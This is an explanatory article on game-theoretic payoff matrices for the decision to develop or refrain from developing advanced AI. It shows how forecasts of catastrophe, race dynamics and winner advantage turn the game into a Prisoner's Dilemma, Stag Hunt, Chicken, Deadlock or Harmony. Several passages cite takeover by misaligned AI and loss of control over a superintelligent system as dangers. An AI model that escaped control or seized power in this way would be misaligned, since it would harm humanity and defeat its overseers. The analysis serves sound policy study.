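# Game-theoretic matrices of the decision to develop or refrain from developing AI when forecasts are disputed

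## The payoff matrix and the choice it describes

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Its simplest tool is the normal-form game, a table that lists the players, the choices open to each, and what each player gets from every combination of choices. The players choose without knowing each other's choice. In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), the table usually has two players and four cells. The players, typically the United States and China or a pair of rival companies, each choose either to develop advanced AI or to refrain. The worry is that each will build a technology that endangers both, even if they would both prefer that neither did.

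The number in a cell is a payoff, which represents how much a player prefers that outcome. A state's payoff can combine wealth, military security and the survival of its population in one number.

Nobody has yet seen the outcomes in the matrix, so anyone assigning payoffs to them must forecast how powerful AI will become and how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. Experts disagree about both. Someone who expects a useful but ordinary technology will assign different payoffs from someone who expects a decisive military advantage for the winner or a serious chance of human extinction, and they may be analyzing different games without realizing it.

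### Reading a matrix

Suppose companies A and B face the table below. The numbers are arbitrary; the first in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B refrains | B develops |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 6, 6 | 0, 10 |
| **A develops** | 10, 0 | 2, 2 |

In the top right cell, A refrains and B develops. A gets 0 and B gets 10, perhaps because B takes the whole market. In the bottom right cell, both develop, and each gets 2 because they split the market and face the dangers of a race.

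If B refrains, A gets 6 by refraining and 10 by developing, so developing is A's best response. If B develops, A gets 0 by refraining and 2 by developing, so developing is again the best response. Developing is therefore A's dominant choice, meaning that it is best for A whatever B does. The payoffs are the same from B's side, so both companies develop and each gets 2, although each would have got 6 if both had refrained.

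A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. "Both develop" is an equilibrium because a company that backed out alone would drop from 2 to 0. "Both refrain" is not, because either company could go from 6 to 10 by developing. The two cells where only one company develops are not equilibria either, because the company that refrained could go from 0 to 2 by developing. "Both develop" is therefore the only equilibrium, even though each company gets 2 there and would get 6 if both refrained.

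Standard game theory assumes that each player is rational, knows that the other is rational, and knows how the other values the outcomes. But where both players have a dominant choice, each needs to know only their own payoffs, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997).

The same entry covers a case in which only one player has a dominant choice. If B's payoff for developing alone is 5 instead of 10, B would prefer to refrain as long as A did. A's payoffs are unchanged, so A still develops. B expects this and develops too, because refraining alone would be worse. Both end up worse off than if both had refrained, even though only A had an incentive to develop while the other refrained.

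### Five games from one table

Each player faces four possible outcomes: both refrain, both develop, only that player develops, or only the other does. How the players rank these outcomes determines which game they are in. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, used such rankings to sort dealings between states, from arms races to tariff wars, into five games. His players "cooperate" or "defect", which in the AI case means refrain or develop.

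The table for A and B is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Developing is the dominant strategy for each player, yet both prefer the outcome where both refrain to the one where both develop. The name comes from a story in which a prosecutor offers each of two suspects, held in separate cells, freedom for informing on the other. Both inform, and both serve longer than if they had kept quiet.

In a Stag Hunt, each player wants to refrain if the other refrains and to develop if the other develops, and both prefer that both refrain. Some authors call it a trust, assurance or coordination game. The name comes from a story that goes back to Rousseau, in which hunters have surrounded a stag. They all eat well if everyone stays in place, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the stag escapes and the others go hungry. The players can therefore fail to reach the outcome they all prefer. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation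 Under the Security Dilemma*, noted that a hunter might expect another to leave because the other may not understand the situation, may be unable to resist a passing rabbit, or may distrust a third member of the group. Voicing the suspicion makes things worse because it gives the rest a reason to leave first.

Chicken takes its name from two drivers heading straight at each other, each of whom wants to swerve only if the other doesn't. In the AI version, each side wants to develop if the other refrains and to refrain if the other develops, because the worst outcome would be for both to develop.

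The remaining two games contain no puzzle, and theorists have mostly ignored them for that reason. In Deadlock developing is dominant and both players prefer that both develop. Oye's example is a pair of superpowers that each like an arms race better than arms control. In Harmony refraining is dominant and both prefer that both refrain. Oye compares it to a world of convinced free traders, who would open their borders whatever anyone else did. (His own test for Harmony is looser: a player must only prefer refraining alone to developing alone.)

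| Game | Usual ranking, best outcome first | What the players do | What would help them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Develop alone, both refrain, both develop, refrain alone | Both develop | Enforcement |
| Stag Hunt | Both refrain, develop alone, both develop, refrain alone | Both refrain or both develop, depending on what each expects | Assurance that the other will refrain |
| Chicken | Develop alone, both refrain, refrain alone, both develop | One develops and the other refrains, with a risk that neither gives way | Enforcement, if both are to refrain |
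| Deadlock | Develop alone, both develop, both refrain, refrain alone | Both develop | Nothing: there is no shared gain to secure |
| Harmony | Both refrain, refrain alone, develop alone, both develop | Both refrain | Nothing: they refrain anyway |

Assurance does not help in the Prisoner's Dilemma between A and B, because if A becomes certain that B will refrain, A can still get 10 by developing instead of 6 by refraining. Enforcement can help by changing the payoffs. Suppose a regulator can reliably detect development and impose a penalty worth 5 on whoever does it. Developing alone then yields 5, less than the 6 from mutual restraint, and developing alongside the other yields −3, less than the 0 from refraining alone. Refraining is now dominant, and the game has become Harmony. A penalty of 3 would be too small, because developing alone would still yield 7. In a Stag Hunt, the players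 need no penalty, only good evidence that the other will refrain, such as inspections that both sides trust.

Misidentifying the game leads to the wrong remedy, and the game is hard to identify because different games can produce the same behaviour. Two companies that are both developing AI might be in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a Stag Hunt where neither trusts the other, or a Deadlock where each is getting what it wants. Oye, borrowing a warning from the political scientist Harrison Wagner, advised anyone who observes conflict to consider Deadlock before asking why the parties missed a common interest. This is difficult for AI because it requires evidence about whether each company would prefer a world in which both had held off, an outcome nobody is choosing.

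### When a ranking is enough

The definitions of the five games use only the order of the payoffs. Changing 10, 6, 2 and 0 in the first table to 4, 3, 2 and 1 leaves it a Prisoner's Dilemma with the same dominant choice and equilibrium. Payoffs are ordinal when only their ranking matters. They are cardinal when their sizes matter too, so that the gap between 2 and 6 means something different from the gap between 2 and 3.

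Each player's ranking of the outcomes is enough to find dominant choices and to check each cell for a Nash equilibrium. Oye goes further and holds that, at least in theory, only the ranking matters in a game played once. That is right for the Prisoner's Dilemma but doubtful for the Stag Hunt, where a player may be unsure what the other will do and then has to weigh how likely each outcome is and how much it is worth.

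An example shows why. Take the first table again and raise the payoff for "both refrain" from 6 to 11. Each company's ranking is now that of a Stag Hunt. Let *q* be the probability, in A's eyes, that B will refrain. A's expected payoff (each possible payoff multiplied by its probability, then added up) is

- 11*q* if A refrains, since A gets 11 when B refrains and 0 when B develops;
- 10*q* + 2(1 − *q*) if A develops.

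Refraining is better when *q* is above two thirds. If the payoff for "both refrain" rises again, to 18, A should refrain as soon as *q* is above one fifth. If it stays at 11 but refraining alone is a disaster, worth −20 instead of 0, A needs to be about 96 percent sure that B will refrain. Both changes move the threshold without changing the ranking of the outcomes. Jervis made the same point about the hunters when he noted that a man who will starve if he eats nothing today is likely to go after the rabbit, even if he prefers venison and trusts his companions.

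The sizes of the payoffs also matter when the outcomes are first ranked. If developing AI brings a 90 percent chance of great wealth and a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, the payoff in that cell is an average of the two, weighted by probability. Whether it ranks above refraining depends on how good the wealth is and how bad the catastrophe is. A matrix that rests on a probabilistic forecast of catastrophe therefore relies on cardinal payoffs, even if it shows only the numbers 1 to 4. Choosing a number to represent such a catastrophe is a separate problem.

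### From RAND to AI

Military planners compared outcomes in this way well before game theory existed. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about rival railways to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If Britain alone built a line, it would gain a defensive advantage at considerable cost. If Russia alone built one, it would gain an offensive advantage. If both built, the advantages would cancel out, and Britain would have wasted a good deal of money but be otherwise no worse off. The memorandum favoured building. It left out the possibility that neither side would build, which Jervis says strongly biased the analysis. With only three cells, the most Britain could hope to do was keep up with Russia or get ahead of it. The fourth might have given the two governments something to negotiate about.

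The Prisoner's Dilemma dates from early 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher were working at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation that had recruited mathematicians to study military strategy. They persuaded two colleagues to play a game with these payoffs a hundred times to see whether people would settle on the equilibrium, but the colleagues did not. John Nash, after whom the equilibrium is named, replied that a hundred rounds are a different game from one round, so the result did not show that defecting once would be irrational. *Some Experimental Games* (Flood, 1958) reported six experiments on how people play and bargain, and suggested ways to modify the theory in response. The mathematician Albert Tucker came up with the story of the prisoners to explain the game to an audience of psychologists. Many accounts also credit him with the name, but according to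 the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy it first appeared in print in a 1957 book by Luce and Raiffa.

The matrix was a natural fit for arms races, which Jervis and Oye both had in mind. Jervis studied the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself tend to make other states less safe. He used the matrices to examine what makes restraint more likely, such as a smaller loss for a state that holds back while the other side arms, and a smaller gain from arming alone.

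Formal work on races to build AI began with a somewhat different model, which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman used in 2016 to study how much safety competing teams would give up to finish first. A 2018 essay applied the matrices of the arms-race literature to AI, with the United States and China as the players. It calculated each payoff as expected benefit minus expected harm, using each side's own beliefs about the odds. Cooperating meant joining a shared regime that might itself produce AI, so it did not necessarily mean refraining. Different numbers produced different games, and the essay gave one example each of the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken, Deadlock and Stag Hunt.

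The Stag Hunt example is actually a Harmony game, because cooperation is the dominant strategy for both players. One player's payoffs are 0.19 if both cooperate, −4.81 for defecting alone, −4.91 for cooperating alone and −10.1 if both defect. This player does better by cooperating whether the other side cooperates (0.19 rather than −4.81) or defects (−4.91 rather than −10.1), and the same is true for the other player. The harm in the example is so large that neither player would want to add to it, so neither needs assurance that the other will cooperate. The two games are easy to confuse because mutual cooperation is the favourite outcome in both, but in a Stag Hunt the best response to defection is to defect.

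RAND has since returned to the Prisoner's Dilemma to study AI. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model two countries racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can substitute for human cognition on most or all economically or militarily relevant tasks. Each country chooses between an "accelerated" path, which gives less priority to reducing risk, and a "baseline" path. These correspond to developing and refraining, except that in the model one of the two countries always ends up with AGI. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma if the expected reward for getting ahead outweighs the shared risk, and a Stag Hunt otherwise. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also starts from a Prisoner's Dilemma between the United States and China. In his model,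 cooperation would bring the highest economic growth, but in equilibrium each country sabotages the other.

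## How a forecast of harm changes the game

A change in how much harm the players expect can turn one of the five games into another. Conitzer (2026) shows this in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* with a game about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds a better AI system, which builds a better one, and so on. The idea goes back at least to the mathematician I. J. Good in 1965 and stayed theoretical for half a century, but AI companies have now begun to pursue it.

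Some attendees at an October 2026 event held by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, thought that companies or countries deciding whether to start recursive self-improvement face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Others disagreed. Vincent Conitzer, an AI researcher and game theorist who attended, wrote down a game to find out what determines whether they face one.

### One number for the risk

Pressing the button means developing, and leaving it alone means refraining. A player gains a benefit of 1 from developing and nothing from a rival's developing. Each player who develops also causes expected damage *r*, which both players suffer in full. Because the benefit is 1, *r* is the ratio of damage to benefit. Conitzer first assumes that the damage adds up, so each player loses 2*r* if both develop.

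| | B refrains | B develops |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 0, 0 | −*r*, 1 − *r* |
| **A develops** | 1 − *r*, −*r* | 1 − 2*r*, 1 − 2*r* |

Suppose first that the players expect little harm and set *r* at 1/4:

| *r* = 1/4 | B refrains | B develops |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 0, 0 | −1/4, 3/4 |
| **A develops** | 3/4, −1/4 | 1/2, 1/2 |

Developing is dominant, and both players prefer the 1/2 they get when both develop to the 0 they get when both refrain. This is Deadlock, so there is no dilemma to solve. At *r* = 3/4 there is one:

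| *r* = 3/4 | B refrains | B develops |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 0, 0 | −3/4, 1/4 |
| **A develops** | 1/4, −3/4 | −1/2, −1/2 |

A developer gains 1 and suffers 3/4 in damage from its own system, so developing leaves it 1/4 better off whether or not the other player develops. But its system also does 3/4 in damage to the other player. If both develop, each ends up at −1/2. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma because each developer bears only half of the damage it causes.

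Now double the damage:

| *r* = 3/2 | B refrains | B develops |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 0, 0 | −3/2, −1/2 |
| **A develops** | −1/2, −3/2 | −2, −2 |

Here, developing hurts the developer more than it helps, so refraining is dominant and the game is Harmony. Conitzer says that most people at the event would put *r* much higher than 3/2. If they are right, and if the damage adds up, the Prisoner's Dilemma is the wrong description, and a company that presses the button has misjudged its own interests.

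### The flammable house

Conitzer then tries the opposite assumption, that a second developer adds no risk at all. Perhaps recursive self-improvement always ends humanity, or perhaps it never does, and nobody knows which. Either way, two attempts are no more dangerous than one. With *r* still at 3/2, the matrix becomes:

| *r* = 3/2, no added risk | B refrains | B develops |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 0, 0 | −3/2, −1/2 |
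| **A develops** | −1/2, −3/2 | −1/2, −1/2 |

Only the bottom right cell has changed, from −2 to −1/2, but neither player has a dominant choice any more. If B refrains, A should refrain. If B develops, A will suffer the damage either way, so it should develop too and get the benefit. Both refraining and both developing are equilibria, so this is a Stag Hunt. Conitzer thinks this game is closer than the Prisoner's Dilemma to an argument people give for developing, namely that the other side will do it anyway.

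He replaces the story about hunters with one about two people who rent the two halves of a house. The builder cut corners and may have used extremely flammable materials. Both tenants like candles. If the materials are that flammable, a single candle will burn down the whole house. A tenant living there alone would never risk lighting one. But once the neighbour has lit a candle, a second one adds no danger, so both tenants can end up with candles burning and neither has a reason to blow theirs out.

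Conitzer questions why the tenants in this story would ever reach the bad equilibrium, since the natural starting point is a house with no candles. His best guess is that they got there gradually. They used to light tiny, harmless candles, and each still expects the other to light one every evening, even though the shops now sell only large ones. AI companies may likewise be so used to everyone developing less ambitious systems that they expect everyone to pursue recursive self-improvement too. He thinks the players should be able to agree on the safer choice. He also worries that the story makes the danger sound too well understood, as if a fire inspection, or better cybersecurity in the case of AI, would be enough to deal with it.

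The more damage the tenants expect from a fire, the less assurance each needs that the other will refrain. In this version of the game, A should refrain if the probability that B will refrain is above 1/*r*, which is two thirds when *r* is 3/2 and one tenth when *r* is 10.

### A map of the games

Conitzer suspects that the right model lies between his two assumptions. The following calculation, which is not in his article, extends his game to those intermediate cases. Let *k* measure how much a second developer adds to the damage, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (as much as the first). If both develop, the damage is (1 + *k*)*r* and each player gets 1 − (1 + *k*)*r*. The other three cells stay the same.

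Each player's best responses depend on two comparisons:

- If the other player refrains, developing yields 1 − *r* and refraining yields 0. Developing is better when *r* is below 1. (Expressed as a probability of catastrophe, this break-even point is the player's risk threshold.)
- If the other player develops, developing yields 1 − (1 + *k*)*r* and refraining yields −*r*. The rival's damage happens in either case, so it drops out of the comparison, and developing is better when *kr* is below 1.

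Together they give four regions:

| | *kr* below 1 | *kr* above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| ***r* below 1** | Deadlock or Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken |
| ***r* above 1** | Stag Hunt | Harmony |

In the top left region, developing is dominant. If (1 + *k*)*r* is below 1, each player gets more than 0 when both develop, so the game is Deadlock. If it is above 1, both would do better if both refrained, so the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

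Conitzer's matrices fit these conditions. In the first three, *k* is 1, so *r* and *kr* are equal. When *r* is 1/4, the total damage is 1/2 and the game is Deadlock. When *r* is 3/4, the total damage is 3/2 but *r* and *kr* are both still below 1, so the game is the Prisoner's Dilemma. When *r* is 3/2, both *r* and *kr* exceed 1 and the game is Harmony. In the flammable house matrix, *r* is also 3/2 but *k* is 0, so *kr* is 0 and the game is a Stag Hunt.

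The next table shows which values of *r* produce each game for a given *k*.

| *k* | Deadlock | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt | Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | below 1 | never | never | above 1 | never |
| 1/2 | below 2/3 | 2/3 to 1 | never | 1 to 2 | above 2 |
| 1 | below 1/2 | 1/2 to 1 | never | never | above 1 |
| 3 | below 1/4 | 1/4 to 1/3 | 1/3 to 1 | never | above 1 |

The Prisoner's Dilemma occurs over the widest range of *r* when *k* = 1, where the damage adds up, and even then *r* has to lie between 1/2 and 1. It never occurs when *k* = 0. Someone who calls the AI race a Prisoner's Dilemma is therefore making a fairly specific forecast that developing is dangerous enough for both sides to regret it, but safe enough that each would still do it alone.

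The game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) similarly changes from Deadlock into a dilemma. In each round, two players who develop unsafely get 2 each, two who develop safely get 1 each, and unsafe development is dominant. But unsafe play also builds up a risk of losing everything at the end. Before counting that risk, two unsafe players earn 68 over the whole race for every 59 that two safe players earn. Mutual safety is therefore the better outcome if the risk exceeds 9/68, or about 13 percent, even though the unsafe choice still has the higher payoff in any single round.

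For a catastrophe that can happen only once, such as extinction, *k* depends on how likely each system is to cause it and whether the systems would fail for the same reason. If each system has an independent 10 percent chance of causing it, the chance that at least one does is 19 percent. The second developer adds 9 points to the first one's 10, so *k* is 0.9. If each system has an independent 50 percent chance, the total is 75 percent and *k* is 0.5. If both systems would fail for the same reason, because the developers use the same flawed method, *k* falls towards 0. Evidence of a shared flaw could therefore turn Harmony into a Stag Hunt, where each developer needs to trust the other to hold back.

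*k* rises above 1 when competition makes each system less safe than if its developer had worked alone. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) expect this in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, arguing that a race would leave less time to make AI safe, draw people and money away from safety research, and tempt otherwise responsible developers to cut corners. Suppose a company working alone would do expected damage of 0.4, but two companies in a race would each do 0.8. The total is then 1.6, so *k* is 3. Developing alone yields 0.6, refraining alone yields −0.4, and both developing yields −0.6. These payoffs make the game Chicken, in which a company gets its best outcome if it convinces the other that it will develop regardless. If both try this, they may get the worst outcome.

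### What else a forecast changes

A forecast about AI also covers how a rival's success would affect everyone else. Conitzer sets this effect at 0, apart from the damage, and says that a positive or negative number would not matter for his argument. He is right about the players' choices, because the rival's success helps or hurts A equally whether A develops or refrains. But the effect can change whether the players regret the result. In his first matrix, with *r* at 1/4, each player gets 1/2 when both develop. Suppose the rival's success also lowers each player's payoff by 1 through lost markets or military security. Each now gets −1/2 and still develops, but would prefer that both had refrained. This turns the game from Deadlock into a Prisoner's Dilemma, even though the players' forecasts of catastrophe have not changed.

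People who disagree about AI often disagree about both quantities. The table below compares three forecasts, using illustrative numbers. In all three, a player's own benefit is 1 and the payoff when both refrain is 0.

| Forecast | Effect of rival's success | *r* | *k* | Both develop | Develop alone | Refrain alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary technology | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | Deadlock |
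| Powerful and controllable | −1 | 0.1 | 1 | −0.2 | 0.9 | −1.1 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| Powerful and uncontrollable | 0 | 3 | 0 | −2 | −2 | −3 | Stag Hunt |

In the first row, a rival's progress helps the other side slightly, because useful inventions spread. In the second row, a rival that succeeds can dominate the other side, and fear of this produces the dilemma even though the risk of an accident is very low. In the third row, neither side can dominate the other, because a state that cannot control its system cannot use it as a weapon. If *k* were 1 instead of 0, the third row would be Harmony.

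The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues for something like the first row. It contends that arms races, accidents and misaligned AI call for very different remedies if AI resembles earlier technologies than if it resembles a humanlike agent. Narayanan's slides of the same title say that AI's transformative effects will unfold over decades, and recommend making society more resilient and helping the technology spread. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that drastic measures designed for uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be ordinary. In the first row, two players who refrain each give up a payoff of 1, but a matrix that scores mutual restraint at 0 does not show this loss.

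The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the forecast point by point. It argues against the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly, that strict speed limits hold back its progress, and that controlling AI is enough without alignment (giving a system the goals its makers intend). The first two disputes matter mainly for how far ahead a winner could get, and the third for *r*.

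In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) change their matrix in steps as their forecast changes. Their players choose whether to race, meaning to put speed first, which corresponds to developing. They begin with the view they oppose, a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets 4 for developing alone, 3 if both refrain, 2 if both develop and 0 for refraining alone. They then argue that a race would bring several dangers, including war, a takeover by misaligned AI and the misuse of AI that works as intended. They therefore lower the payoff for both developing from 2 to 1, but the game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma. Finally, they lower the payoff for developing alone from 4 to 3 because they doubt that the winner would gain complete dominance. Developing is then no longer strictly better whatever the other player does, because both choices give 3 if the other refrains.

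Even then, the matrix gives little reason to refrain. Developing alone and both refraining are now each worth 3, but if the other side develops, developing is worth 1 and refraining 0. A player with the slightest doubt about the other should therefore develop. But their risk argument may justify lowering the payoff for developing alone further, since a country that rushes ahead alone can also lose control of its system. If that payoff were 2.5, the game would be a Stag Hunt, and a player would do better to refrain if it thought the other side more than two-thirds likely to refrain.

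*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models the winner's advantage separately from the harm of losing control. In the model, when the winner's advantage is smaller, the prospect of a less severe catastrophe is enough for two self-interested states to both pause. Moderate uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence also favors a pause, because neither side can count on winning.

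People who share the third forecast, and even agree that *r* is 3, may still have different damage in mind. At the FAR.AI event, Conitzer's working group tried to list the conditions under which starting recursive self-improvement would be acceptable. The suggestions ranged from fixing software vulnerabilities to preventing an AI from taking over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer concluded that the members were imagining different outcomes, of which he distinguishes three. AI might become much better at what it does now, such as hacking and proving theorems. It might run factories and robots on its own while still reasoning in terms people can follow. Or it might come to understand the world in ways people cannot grasp, so that asking for their opinion would be like asking a dog whether to move to Japan or Turkey.

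### The Manhattan Trap

Those who want the United States to race for superintelligence usually rely on the second forecast, that the technology is powerful enough to decide who dominates and that the winner can control it. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that these two beliefs are hard to reconcile. Their title refers to proposals for an AI programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. They accept the assumptions behind these proposals for the sake of argument and ask what else would be true if they held.

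The first assumption is that superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks, would give a decisive military advantage to the first state that has it. This would require capabilities to advance suddenly, since rivals could keep pace with gradual progress, and superintelligence would have to defeat a nuclear deterrent. The second assumption is that states understand all this and act rationally to protect their survival.

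Katzke and Futerman derive three dangers from these assumptions. The first is war. If an American project would soon make China's nuclear weapons useless, China would have reason to attack the project before it was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or a limited conventional strike. The United States could avoid an attack if China did not understand the stakes, but then, they argue, the United States would have no rival to race against. It could try to keep the project secret, but a project of this size would be hard to hide. China might also hold back if it expected to win the race, which would require the race to be close.

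The second danger is losing control. A system that can overwhelm a superpower's armed forces would be among the worst to lose control of. The sudden leap in capability that would provide the advantage would also leave little time to develop new methods of control, and the old ones might not work on a much more capable system. Katzke and Futerman claim that loss of control is more likely if superintelligence is decisive than if it is not, but they do not estimate the probability.

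The third danger is that whoever controlled the system would have the same decisive advantage over the rest of their own country, and could use it to end the liberal democracy that the race was meant to defend.

They conclude that the two states are in a Stag Hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. (Their matrix, read in the usual order, gives 2 to a state that refrains alone and 0 to one that develops alone, which would make refraining dominant. It becomes the game they describe if the second number in each cell belongs to the row player.)

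Their argument that the prize and the danger are linked is persuasive, and two criticisms partly support it. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any country could get far enough ahead to dominate, since rivals can steal its models or sabotage its data centres. If either objection is right, winning is worth less, and a rival has less reason to start a war over it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that if AI did put one country far ahead by rapidly improving itself, the speed of that progress would make it harder for the country to stay in control.

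It is less clear whether this is a Stag Hunt. A Stag Hunt requires that developing alone be worse than mutual restraint, so showing that a race between two developers is terrible is not enough. Some of the dangers would shrink if the rival refrained, because a lone developer has less reason to hurry or neglect safety. If developing carefully and alone is fairly safe, then *r* is below 1, and a dangerous race produces Chicken or a Prisoner's Dilemma. Katzke and Futerman can answer that a rival might attack a lone developer too, and that the domestic danger does not depend on a race. The case for a Stag Hunt therefore depends heavily on those two claims.

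Expected damage also has to grow faster than the benefit. Suppose a modest technology offers a benefit of 10 and expected damage of 2, so that *r* is 0.2. If superintelligence multiplies both by ten, *r* is still 0.2 and the case for developing is as strong as before. With the benefit at 100, expected damage would have to grow more than fiftyfold to push *r* above 1. This could happen, because a decisive technology would make losing control both more likely and more harmful, and the two increases multiply. But this reasoning shows only that expected damage would rise, not by how much.

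Katzke and Futerman avoid this problem by assuming that states care most about survival. If its rival has given up, a state that wants only to be safe gains nothing by developing, so any extra danger is reason enough to refrain, but a state that also wants wealth or supremacy still gains something by developing. Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration has declared that it aims for "global AI dominance" while showing little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned. A leader who expected to control the system personally might also welcome the concentration of power that Katzke and Futerman count as a danger.

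A government can also partly believe that superintelligence will be decisive, which weakens the argument about war. Rendall and colleagues doubt that a nuclear power would attack another over research that looks harmless, especially while political leaders regard superintelligence as science fiction. They add that this could change if one side's AI were visibly improving itself, since the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. Katzke and Futerman can reply that leaders who dismiss superintelligence have no reason to race for it either. But a one-in-ten chance that it will be decisive could justify spending billions on research without justifying an attack on a nuclear power. A government might also want to finish before a rival that is unconcerned today becomes alarmed.

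Supporters of racing also argue that it could help safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essay made an influential case for an American race, argued that a comfortable lead could provide time for safety work at the critical moment. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present a related argument on the supporters' behalf: researchers learn most about alignment from the most advanced systems and may need those systems' help, so holding back development would also hold back safety research. They answer that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of systems before the next arrives. Katzke and Futerman reply to Aschenbrenner that the United States may not be able to use its lead this way. If China is far behind, it has reason to attack, and if it is close enough to keep competing, the United States cannot risk slowing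 down.

A hypothetical case from Katzke and Futerman shows how much trust restraint might require. The United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it refrains, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will develop superintelligence, which would lead to either a loss of control or Chinese dominance. Katzke and Futerman treat these two outcomes as equally bad. A state that cares only about survival would therefore develop superintelligence, accepting the 10 percent risk to avoid the 20 percent one.

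They use the example to show how a rational state could knowingly endanger humanity, and they argue that verification could be far from perfect and still prevent this. Their matrix supports the claim about verification. It assigns 10 to mutual restraint, 2 to developing alone, 1 to both developing and 0 to refraining alone, so a state should refrain if it thinks the other is more than 11 percent likely to refrain. In the example, however, the United States would have to be more than 90 percent sure that China will refrain, and it is only 80 percent sure. The thresholds differ so much because refraining alone is only slightly worse than a race in the matrix, while in the example it is as bad as extinction.

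## What refraining means and what losing costs

A state considering whether to refrain has to ask what its rival could still do to it, and the answer depends on what refraining means. If both states refrain, that could mean that nobody builds superintelligence, that one of them still builds it but more slowly, or that both pause until they know how to build it safely and then one of them does. Recent models define refraining differently, and they reach different results even when they share a forecast of the danger.

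### If both refrain, nobody builds

Many people who want to keep developing AI admit that it is dangerous but say they cannot stop, because a rival would then build it first. They are describing a Prisoner's Dilemma. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher on the discussion site LessWrong, disputes that description.

In the post's model, if neither state develops, nothing changes and both get 0. A state that develops alone keeps control of its system with probability 1 − *p*. It then gets *W*, and its rival, now at its mercy, gets *L*, a negative number. With probability *p* it loses control, and both get *D*, the payoff of catastrophe, which is also negative. If both develop, each has an even chance of finishing first, and only the winner's system matters. The game is symmetric, so one state's payoffs are enough:

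| One state's payoff | Rival refrains | Rival develops |
|---|---|---|
| **Refrain** | 0 | (1 − *p*)*L* + *pD* |
| **Develop** | (1 − *p*)*W* + *pD* | (1 − *p*)(*W* + *L*)/2 + *pD* |

Let *W* be 1, *L* be −1 and *D* be −9, so that catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good.

| *p* | Both refrain | Develop alone | Both develop | Refrain alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0.5 | −0.45 | −1.4 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
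| 20% | 0 | −1 | −1.8 | −2.6 | Stag Hunt |

The game changes at the value of *p* where developing alone is worth exactly 0. Write |*D*| for the size of *D* without its minus sign. Developing alone is worth more than 0 when (1 − *p*)*W* is greater than *p*|*D*|, which is the same as saying that *W* is greater than *p*(*W* + |*D*|). The break-even point is therefore

*p* = *W* / (*W* + |*D*|).

This is the state's risk threshold, which is 10 percent in the example. It would be 1 percent if catastrophe were 99 times as bad as winning is good, and 50 percent if catastrophe were only as bad as winning is good. It is harder to say whether anyone can know that ratio.

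*L* does not appear in the formula because the threshold concerns a rival that refrains, and a state can lose the race only if its rival develops. If the rival does develop, developing beats refraining by (1 − *p*)(*W* − *L*)/2, which is positive whenever *p* is below 1. A worse defeat increases this advantage but does not change which choice is better. Fear of losing, however great, therefore cannot turn a Stag Hunt into a Prisoner's Dilemma.

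The threshold is the same break-even point as *r* = 1 in Conitzer's game. A catastrophe costs the developer |*D*| and also the win it would otherwise have had, so the expected damage is *p*(*W* + |*D*|). Dividing by the benefit, *W*, gives

*r* = *p*(1 + |*D*|/*W*).

At *p* = 5 percent, *r* is 0.5, and at 20 percent it is 2. The second developer adds no danger in the LessWrong model, so *k* is 0. In Conitzer's game, an *r* below 1 with *k* at 0 gives Deadlock. The LessWrong model instead gives a Prisoner's Dilemma because the winner takes something from the loser. If *L* were only −0.5, the LessWrong model would also give Deadlock when *p* is below about 2.7 percent, because a race would then be worth running for both players.

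Although *L* has no effect on the threshold, it strongly affects how much the players must trust each other. At *p* = 20 percent, refraining raises a state's payoff by 1 if the rival also refrains (from −1 to 0) and lowers it by 0.8 if the rival develops (from −1.8 to −2.6). Refraining is therefore better if the rival is more than 44 percent likely to refrain. If defeat is as bad as catastrophe, so that *L* is −9, refraining while the rival develops lowers the payoff by 4 instead of 0.8, and the state needs to be 80 percent sure that its rival will refrain. States also need a lot of trust just above the threshold. With *L* back at −1 and *p* at 11 percent, the game is already a Stag Hunt, but a state should refrain only if it is about 90 percent sure that its rival will too.

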